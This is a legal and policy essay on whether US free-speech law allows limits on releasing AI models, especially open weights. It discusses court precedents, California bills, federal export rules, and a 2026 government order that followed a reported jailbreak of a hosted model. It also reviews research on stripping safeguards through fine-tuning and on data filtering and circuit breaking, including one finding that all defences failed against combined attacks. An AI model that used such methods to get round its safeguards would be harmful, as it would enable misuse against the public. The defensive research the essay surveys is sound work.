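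His reasoning would count against any safeguard for open weights that depends on the user's honesty. A clause in the model's terms of use won't deter someone planning a biological attack. Technical safeguards depend instead on how hard they are to remove.

The appeals court in Washington had gone further than the Supreme Court by assuming that strict scrutiny applied, and it still upheld the law. A national security law can therefore survive even the strictest test, at least when the government has spent years looking for another solution.

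### Why the results differed

The largest difference between these cases is how easily the government could have tested its claims. Massachusetts police could have prosecuted a few people and seen whether the entrances cleared, but the federal government could not test what China would ask of ByteDance. In *TikTok*, the justices quoted their earlier remark from *Humanitarian Law Project* that information about such threats "can be difficult to obtain". This is a sensible reason for some deference, but it has the awkward consequence that a government may have to prove less when it knows less.

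The government's effort to find a milder solution also mattered. American officials negotiated with ByteDance throughout 2021 and 2022 before rejecting its proposed agreement, while Massachusetts had barely used the laws it already had. McCullen was also speaking to strangers on a public sidewalk, where American courts protect speech most strongly. The other two laws concerned designated terrorist groups and a company under the influence of a foreign adversary.

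### Which reading a release limit would receive

If the government limited model releases to prevent biological weapons or cyberattacks, courts would probably defer to its judgment about the danger itself, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. Officials can't count future attacks, and some of their evidence would come from intelligence agencies. They would still need a public record to support the limit. The justices in *TikTok* did not consider the government's classified evidence, and Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice.

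*TikTok* is also the more likely precedent on milder alternatives if Congress passes a content-neutral law after officials have tried other measures. The law in that case was a conditional ban that would end if ByteDance sold the platform. A release limit that ended once a model passed a safety test would be similar, while a permanent ban on open weights would be more like the buffer zone. *TikTok* also weakens the argument that a limit is pointless while foreign models remain available, because the Court said the government need not solve a whole problem at once. Under strict scrutiny, a judge could still count the availability of foreign models against the limit.

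The regulator's hardest question may be whether a safety test is content-neutral. One of the Court's reasons for calling the TikTok law neutral was that the company could not escape it by changing what appeared on the platform. A developer often could escape a capability limit by changing the model, for instance by leaving virology papers out of its training data, which makes the limit look content-based. A threshold based on computing power would avoid this problem. The Court also cited the law in *Humanitarian Law Project* as one that regulates speech by its "function or purpose", which gives a developer some support for the argument Jones made about the gun files.

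An order from the executive branch alone would be harder to defend in court. Congress passed the TikTok law by large majorities, and the Court deferred to its judgement. When President Trump tried to restrict TikTok in 2020 under an emergency powers statute, federal judges blocked him because he had exceeded the authority it gave him. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) considers the government's remaining path to regulating open-weight models narrow. That seems right for executive action, but probably too pessimistic about a carefully drafted act of Congress.

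A rule that singled out one company would also need a reason specific to that company. In *TikTok*, the reason was ByteDance's ties to China, and the Court stressed that a law targeting anyone else would require a separate inquiry. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would be harder to defend because Lawfare reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

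A limit on Chinese open-weight models would be the easiest to justify under *TikTok*. The Court noted that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a Chinese developer could not bring the free-speech claim an American company could. Americans who wanted to download the model could still sue, as Lamont did over his magazine, but *TikTok* would not fit their case perfectly. The law in that case was meant to stop data from flowing to China, and a person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer need not send any data there. The government would have to identify some other danger, such as hidden flaws in the model, and support it with evidence.

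## Three American limits on AI release, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, American legislators and officials produced three measures that concerned AI models, unlike the precedents discussed so far. Only California's SB 1047 would have kept a company from publishing weights, and the governor vetoed it. The other two applied to closed models, but the Commerce Department's reasons for them would also matter in a dispute over open weights.

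| Measure | What it limited | Effect on open weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Release of very large models that might help cause a catastrophe | Would have blocked some releases | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| Federal export rule (January 2025) | Sending the weights of the largest closed models abroad | Exempt | The Commerce Department declined to enforce it |
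| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Foreign nationals' use of two hosted models | None | The Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days |

### SB 1047 and its defenders

As Lawfare described it shortly after the California senate passed it in 2024, the bill covered models trained with very large amounts of computing power and models that could match them. A developer could comply by certifying that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone create a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. A developer that could not certify this had to take precautions to prevent such uses.

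An open-weight developer cannot screen requests or ban users, so the essay accepted that the bill would restrict some open releases. The developer of a harmless open model could still have certified it and published the weights. Legislators softened the bill over the summer, and the version that reached the governor required reasonable care against catastrophic harm instead of certification.

The Lawfare essay argued that SB 1047 was constitutional, though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. It said that the bill regulated weights because of what they do, and that courts have upheld such rules even for source code, which people can read. It compared the bill to a burn ban in a dry year, which a state prone to wildfires may impose even though protesters then can't burn an effigy. If a judge decided that weights were partly expressive, the essay expected intermediate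 scrutiny, under which a rule "need not be the least speech-restrictive means of advancing the Government's interests".

That states intermediate scrutiny correctly, as *Ward* shows. But it helps California only if the bill is content-neutral, and the essay's own example makes this doubtful. The example is a hypothetical regulation requiring red teaming, in which experts try to get a model to design a new biological weapon. The model fails if it produces a design that would work. The red team has to read the model's answers to judge this, unlike an inspector enforcing a burn ban, who doesn't have to read anything.

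The comparison also understates how long the restriction might last. A burn ban ends when it rains, but the essay conceded that nobody knew a reliable way to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, and that a developer might have to shelve a model until safety research advanced significantly. For an open-weight developer, the wait could last years.

As a fallback, the essay argued that the outputs in question would "almost certainly" fall into a category of speech that governments may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime or material help for foreign terrorists. This is too confident, because the Supreme Court's terrorism ruling in *Humanitarian Law Project* covered people who worked with a terrorist group, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not working with one.

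SB 1047 would easily have passed rational basis review. It would probably also have passed intermediate scrutiny, because it left developers free to publish models they could show to be safe. According to the essay, a version of the bill could still fail, for instance if regulators rejected every certification without reading it. Under strict scrutiny, California would have had to prove that milder measures could not prevent the same catastrophes.

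### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. A law that met his objection would have to test what models can do, and a court is more likely to call such a rule content-based.

A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't let California stop a release.

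If the state revived SB 1047, a developer could point to SB 53 as the milder alternative. California would have a good answer, because under SB 53 a company could publish a careful plan, release its weights and report an incident a month later, when thousands of people had copies. But disclosure might still prevent harm by making developers more cautious, and under *Ashcroft* the state would have to prove that it did not. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the state can now collect evidence of its effect from companies' plans and incident reports. If the legislature passed a stricter law without looking at that evidence, it would repeat Massachusetts' mistake in *McCullen*, where the state had barely used the laws it already had.

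Disclosure laws can also raise free-speech problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and found that those requirements probably failed. SB 53 is easier to defend because it requires companies to disclose safety practices rather than controversial opinions.

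### What federal officials found in 2024

In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time".

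NTIA considered only the marginal risks of future releases, because restrictions do little about weights that people already have. On this basis, it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

NTIA warned that signs of danger "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released", and it considered reversing the release of weights infeasible. A government that must prove danger before restricting speech would therefore often have to wait until the restriction could no longer work.

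NTIA proposed watching closed models. It expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years, and called this interval the "policymaking runway". If a closed model can already break into computer systems, officials can measure that ability before anyone releases an open model that has it. That measurement would be much better evidence for a court than a prediction, but it would not show how much harm a particular open release would add, which also depends on what other models and tools people have by then.

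NTIA thought that banning the publication of weights, or allowing only hosted access, would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence of risk. It also discussed milder measures, such as developers giving weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages. Governments could also restrict the physical materials needed for a weapon, and email services could improve their phishing filters. NTIA wrote that in many cases the most effective measures would target these later steps toward harm rather than the weights.

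In an appendix, NTIA sketched how officials might choose between restricting models and restricting materials. If someone with a master's degree could use a model to make a weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the model or the materials. If an average person could use a model to make the weapon from materials that were already heavily regulated, the only option in the sketch was to restrict models. NTIA meant this as an illustration, but it resembles the reasoning behind the least restrictive means requirement, since officials turn to the model once they have used the measure that doesn't burden speech.

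Both sides could use NTIA's report in a lawsuit under strict scrutiny. A developer would ask which of the report's milder measures the government had tried. The government could reply that it had studied the alternatives for years before acting, as it did with TikTok.

### The export rule and its exemption

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security turned this cautious view of open weights into a legal exemption. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, but only if the model was closed. Companies based in 19 listed places, including the United States, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The bureau would presumptively refuse licences for most other recipients.

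The bureau worried about theft and diversion. It reasoned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to all of the model's abilities, and that further copying would be hard to stop after even one diversion.

The exemption for open weights seems inconsistent with this reasoning, because a company that needed a licence to send its weights to a single Swiss customer could have posted them online for anyone without one. The bureau defended the exemption by saying that it knew of no open-weight model at the time trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones, whose developers guarded them closely, and found that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups used open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies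 had built many of the leading translation applications with them.

The bureau also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. A single very capable open release would therefore have freed every weaker closed model from the licence requirement. The bureau had in effect written a marginal-risk test into law. The rule shared that test's main weakness, which is that each open release would have made the next step look less risky.

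For closed models, the bureau chose milder measures where it could. It let foreigners use even the most advanced models through apps and APIs. It left weaker models uncontrolled because their weights were already stored around the world, so a licence requirement "would be ineffective".

A First Amendment challenge to the rule as written would have been weak. A company that sends closed weights to a foreign data centre isn't publishing anything, so a judge would probably have applied rational basis review and upheld the rule.

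Without the exemption, the rule would have been much harder to defend. Developers would have needed a licence before posting weights where foreigners could download them, and the bureau would usually have presumed against granting it. This requirement would have resembled the encryption scheme that failed in *Bernstein*, and it would have needed clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. If the procedure was sound, the rule might still have passed intermediate scrutiny, because its threshold was content-neutral and people could have used the models through APIs. It would probably have failed strict scrutiny, because six months earlier another agency in the same department had found the evidence for restrictions insufficient and listed several milder measures.

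### Whether the findings bind a later regulator

An agency's earlier findings do not prevent Congress from passing a law, and the agency itself may change its position. It normally has to explain the change, and the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that it must explain more fully if its new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings. This duty hardly applies to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that it did not have to publish a proposal and invite comments before issuing the rule, and the statute that exempts it from that requirement also exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action.

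The bureau also worded its findings to leave room for later revision, writing that the benefits "currently" outweighed the risks and that the government would keep monitoring open models.

The findings would matter more as evidence in a free-speech case, because export-control law cannot override the First Amendment. A developer would ask what had changed since January 2025, and the government could point to an open-weight model that had crossed the 10^26 threshold or caught up with the best closed models. Researchers and small companies would still benefit from open-weight models as they improved, but those benefits would not decide the case under strict scrutiny. The bureau weighed benefits against risks, but a court would ask whether a milder measure would work as well as a ban, which neither the bureau nor NTIA tried to measure.

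In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it formally and issue a replacement. More than a year later, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

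### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2025, the Commerce Department treated API access as the safe way to share a powerful model, but in June 2026 it restricted that access too.

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public model, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes as essentially Mythos with guardrails. The firm reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. In response, Anthropic shut off both models worldwide.

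The government was apparently reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that researchers had used one to reach Fable's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but if its account is right, that demonstration showed almost no marginal risk.

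Anthropic argued that it already had milder protections. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and outside experts for thousands of hours before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. The company conceded that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, and warned that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry. The *Ashcroft* majority reasoned similarly that filters could be an adequate alternative even though they sometimes failed.

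The order's legal basis was doubtful for reasons unrelated to speech. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The department also relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, yet it applied the order to every foreign national.

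Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23, as The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that the order exceeded the department's powers under federal statutes, including the export-control law. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably made the case moot because it left little for a judge to block. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the government could easily repeat what it did. But a ruling on the department's statutory powers would not decide whether restricting a model restricts speech.

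If someone challenged such an order on free-speech grounds, it would survive rational basis review, but intermediate scrutiny would be harder to survive. The concern about hacking is about function, which helps the government, but a letter without details gives a court little to defer to. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but foreigners living in the United States do, as do the Americans who lost access. The government left Anthropic no practical way to keep serving Americans, though it could say that it never told the company to cut them off.

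The order would almost certainly have failed strict scrutiny, because the department itself accepted milder measures within 18 days.

### Why a fix could replace the ban

On June 26, the department exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the limit on Mythos 5. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

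The government could argue that the ban produced the fix, and that a short ban while engineers work on a problem is a mild measure. That is a reasonable defence of the first few days, but it doesn't explain why officials could not have asked for the fix first, since Anthropic had already been testing the safeguards with them. The fix also kept programmers from using the stronger model for some ordinary work, just as the AOL filter in the COPA trial blocked some innocent pages.

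This exchange was possible because Anthropic still controlled the models. Every request passed through its systems, so it could send some to a weaker model. Customers who came back on July 1 got the changed version. If the new safeguards had failed, the department could have reimposed the ban and Anthropic could have switched the models off again, so the government took only a limited risk in accepting a fix that might not work.

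Once a model's weights are public, someone who wants its dangerous ability has no reason to adopt a corrected version. The developer also can't redirect requests to a weaker model, because it never receives them. A government ban would not help much either, since thousands of people would already have the weights.

The government and a developer could still make a similar bargain before publication. An agency might hold back a release until the developer had removed a dangerous ability or added safeguards that were hard to undo. But the agency would have to rely entirely on testing. Researchers reportedly got past Fable's safeguards within days of its launch, despite thousands of hours of tests. That led to an 18-day interruption of the hosted model, but an agency would have had no way to correct its mistake if the weights had been published.

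A developer could cite the Fable 5 episode as good evidence that safeguards can replace a ban on hosted models. It is weak evidence for open models, because the government accepted safeguards that it could still have tightened later.

### The reviews that followed

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a less restrictive process through Executive Order 14409. That June 2 order invited developers to show the government certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress quotes a clause under which Executive Order 14409 did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

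The process soon looked less voluntary. On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, argues that the order against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. HSF Kramer also questioned how voluntary the reviews were.

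A court need not accept the government's description of the process as voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court treated the notices as an informal prior restraint because distributors did not feel free to ignore them. If releasing a model counts as speech, a developer could argue that the review process is also an informal prior restraint, and what happened to Anthropic would be its best evidence. But a developer might never sue. OpenAI got its approval in 12 days, and a company that will need approval for its next model has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the reviewers.

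The White House said it had completed a fuller framework for the reviews on August 1, but it did not publish the framework. On September 1, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for details. Allen (2026) writes for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government had not disclosed what the framework contained, which companies took part or what law authorized it. A mandatory review with secret standards would probably fail the requirements for licensing speech, regardless of the evidence about milder alternatives.

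The framework reportedly covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, found it unclear why the White House had left out open weights. If officials had been mainly worried about irreversible releases, they would have started with open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, explained its exemption in 2025 by saying that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. That reason becomes less convincing as open models catch up, and since July 2026 the debate in Washington has turned to proposals that would cover open models.

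## Can safer open-weight releases do the work of a ban?

A developer fighting a ban on open-weight models would have to name a milder alternative, most obviously a safer release. Engineers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, make safeguards harder to remove, test how much harm a model could do, or host it for a while before publishing the weights. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to prove that each of these measures would protect the public less well than a ban. The most useful evidence from a commercial product comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that reduced the hacking ability of its newest model in October 2026.

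### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew steadily with that training, although nobody had set out to build a hacking model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the growth to some security material in the general training data and some security exercises among the tasks the model practised during reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes.

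Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company may also have been responding to China's proposal, a week earlier, to ban exports of some AI hacking technology.

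To measure the effect, Moonshot ran the released model and a similar version trained without the removal on the same tasks. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

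The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier seems right that the effect is more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests. The 81 percent success rate is also for the model as Moonshot published it, and someone who fine-tuned it on security material could probably recover some of the lost performance.

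These figures would help a government defend a ban. The government lost *Playboy* because nobody had compared the two measures, whereas Moonshot compared two versions of the same model and found that the safeguard left most of the dangerous ability in place.

### Why marginal risk decides the comparison

A ban would still leave some harm, because attackers would have older open-weight models, hosted models they can trick, and ordinary hacking tools. The ability that remains in a safer model therefore does not settle the legal question. A safer release is as effective as a ban only if the marginal risk of the safeguarded model, meaning the harm it adds to what would happen under the ban, is close to zero.

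Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk the usual measure in this debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that anyone assessing a risk should:

1. identify the threat
2. estimate how much of it exists without open models
3. describe the defences already in place
4. present evidence of what open models add
5. consider how easily society could defend against the addition
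6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies, they found that many had skipped the comparison with what people could already do. For example, a study might show that a model can explain some dangerous biology without checking whether a web search would have produced the same explanation. They also judged that open models then added little to the risk of hacking. That judgment was reasonable in 2024, but the models have changed a great deal since.

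Later researchers have mostly measured marginal risk by giving different models the same tasks. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes did this for Kimi K3 in July 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST. In one exercise, models attacked a simulated company network through a long series of steps. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

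By this measure, K3 added something to what open models could do, but much less than it would have if nobody had access to the leading American models. The comparison with the American models slightly understates the risk K3 added, because a company that hosts a model can watch for attacks and ban the attacker. According to The Decoder, the British institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

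Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open models the firm had tested before. K3 kept track of what it had done and recovered from failed approaches. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on one of the firm's benchmarks, so a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date within months.

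For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the answer depends on which models and tests a court uses for comparison. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, 48 points above Kimi K3 but below the 85.7 percent that Moonshot recorded for DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash. The new release therefore did not raise the best open-weight score on that test. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked the two models the other way round. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64 percent on the firm's index of hacking ability, while a version of V4.1-Flash scored 57 percent. A judge who found both tests credible could easily call the comparison a tie, in which case the developer would win under *Playboy*.

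A developer will ask a court to compare its model with those already on the market. The government should object to that comparison, because a ban on a whole class of models would prevent a series of releases, not just one. A fair test of a general ban would compare a world with all of the future releases to a world with none. But an American law could not prevent all of them, because Moonshot and DeepSeek can keep publishing from China.

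None of these scores measures harm directly. A model that solves an exercise on a prepared computer may still fail against a company that notices the intrusion, and most people who download a model don't want to attack anyone. To estimate harm, officials would also need to know how many attackers lack only the skill that the model supplies. Discussions of marginal risk often consider only test scores, probably because they are much easier to collect than that number.

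### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Filtering has worked considerably better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, but training them from scratch let the researchers isolate the effect of filtering.

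The researchers began with a list of suspicious terms taken from 24,453 technical documents. A program flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a looser version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. This review used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

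The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored low on these questions, with no observed loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 rounds of adjustment. O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier safeguards had trouble withstanding more than a few dozen.

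This is strong evidence that the safeguard resists casual misuse. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard would resist a well-funded group, which could train the models on far more than 300 million tokens. That amount is only about 0.05 percent of the text in their original training. The safeguard held up to that point, but the experiment did not test it further. The test questions are also only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because nobody wants to publish a test of the real thing.

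O'Brien and colleagues found a larger gap in filtering. The filtered models lacked the dangerous facts but could still reason about them and use them if someone supplied a document containing them. A model connected to a search engine can find such documents itself.

How much this gap matters again depends on marginal risk. If existing open-weight models can read the same documents equally well, a filtered model adds little risk, and filtering might be as effective as a ban. But if the new model reasons much better than anything already available, the added risk comes from its reasoning, and removing facts from its memory does not help much. Filtering is therefore likely to become a weaker substitute for a ban as models improve, even if the filters work as well as they do now.

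### Making the missing knowledge harder to restore

Researchers have since looked for ways to strengthen filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting it to predict the unwanted material less well. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. With a model of 1 billion weights, restoring the missing knowledge took an attacker more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did with filtering alone. The trade-off between resistance and the model's other knowledge also improved as the models grew, which is encouraging because many safety techniques have only worked on small models.

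*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. A biology textbook with one dangerous paragraph could then stay in the training data. This also matters legally, because a milder alternative is more attractive when it burdens less lawful inquiry. The 8.4 percent of documents that O'Brien and colleagues discarded must have included a good deal of harmless science.

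Biology also has models that work with genes and proteins rather than text. The makers of Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, left out certain viral genomes. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody could say how much protection the omission had given, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trained protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measured the computing power needed to recover the lost ability. A court would need this kind of comparison for each type of model, because a result for a chatbot proves little about a protein model.

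A government could argue that all of these methods work only during training, so a developer whose model is already finished can't use them without starting again. An alternative can defeat a restriction only if it is available. If a rule is announced well before training begins, the developer has time to filter, but officials can also fairly answer the charge that they ignored a milder measure, since they could simply require the filtering.

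### Safeguards added to a finished model

A developer with a finished model can instead train it to resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving other text alone. They chose circuit breaking because earlier tests had found it the best existing method. They also tried a variant that disturbs the model's internal signals during training so that the safeguard withstands interference.

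Filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as well as these methods. O'Brien and colleagues left out another well-known technique designed to survive fine-tuning because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier researchers had found it resisted attacks poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

Circuit breaking made a filtered model less able to use dangerous information that someone supplied, so the two methods covered some of each other's weaknesses. But all the defences failed when an attacker combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A government could therefore prove fairly easily that tamper-resistance training alone is less effective than withholding the weights. It would be harder to prove this for filtering and circuit breaking together, because only a more capable attacker can defeat the combination, and that attacker is also more likely to succeed without the model.

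### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts that appear in a fairly small body of technical writing, and a filter can remove much of that writing from a model's training data. Hacking depends more on skills that every good programmer has. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code closely and noticing where it does something its author did not intend, and fixing the flaw requires the same skill.

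In Artificial Analysis's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 67 percent of a set of general computing tasks, up from 13 percent for Kimi K3, and its hacking scores also rose sharply. Moonshot had removed the hacking exercises from the model's training, but it could not remove the programming skill without ruining the product.

The biology and hacking results are not fully comparable. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, while Moonshot removed security data from later stages of training and built on an existing model that could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. A model trained from scratch without security material might do noticeably worse at hacking. But it would still learn to program, so filtering seems unlikely ever to work as well for hacking as it does for biology.

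Biology may also come to resemble hacking as AI systems take over more laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on practical tasks such as designing DNA fragments, operating a liquid-handling robot, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. It recommends safeguards against screening evasion for all users, and graded access to the other two abilities, which ordinary researchers need. Programming a laboratory robot is close to ordinary coding, so removing papers about viruses from the training data would probably do little to stop a model from learning it.

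Defence also works differently in cybersecurity and biology. Moonshot made a serious argument that open weights help organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that security experts rarely examine. Once a programmer fixes a flaw, the same attack stops working on every updated computer. Biology has defences too, such as better screening by DNA suppliers, but nobody can protect the world's population against a new virus overnight. A government would therefore have stronger evidence that filtering fails in cybersecurity, where more of the harm can be repaired, than in biology, where a mistake could be far worse. A single rule for all dangerous models would fit one of the two fields badly.

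### Testing the worst case before release

Ordinary safety tests reveal little about an open-weight model because they measure its behavior with safeguards on. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They trained one version further on difficult biology tasks with web access, and another on hacking competitions.

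Neither version did as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

This is the right kind of test for a release decision. It examines what happens after safeguards fail and compares the result with other open-weight models to estimate marginal risk. An agency that required this test would block only models that proved dangerous, which would burden developers far less than a general ban.

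A worst-case test can miss the worst case. OpenAI had skilled researchers and plenty of computing power, so few attackers in 2025 could have done better, but a published model stays available while techniques for fine-tuning it improve. People can also connect the old weights to tools that did not exist when the testers finished. Outsiders may quickly find what the testers missed, as they reportedly did with Fable 5, and for an open-weight model that mistake would be permanent.

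Such an experiment may also cost too much for a university that fine-tunes a small model for translation, though a large company can afford it. A universal requirement would fall mostly on harmless releases. An agency could follow the reasoning of the 2025 export rule by exempting models that are clearly weaker than those already published, and focus on the few that might let attackers do more.

Mandatory testing protects the public only if officials can block the release of a model that fails. A developer who proposes such testing as a less restrictive alternative to a ban is therefore proposing a narrower limit on release, though that may still be enough to defeat the ban.

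### Hosting first and publishing later

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, when it published GPT-2, an early language model, in progressively larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse.

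Delaying the release of the weights lets the company see what people do with the model while it hosts it, and correct problems. It also gives defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get a copy that nobody monitors. Twelve days may be enough for a cloud company that updates its systems every day, but it is far too short for a hospital whose scanners run on software that the manufacturer updates once a year.

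The company also learns less from the delay than it might hope. Attackers who know that the weights will be released in two weeks can wait for them, so there will be less misuse during the hosted period than after the public release. In biology, the delay helps defenders even less, because a few weeks' warning is not enough time to develop a vaccine.

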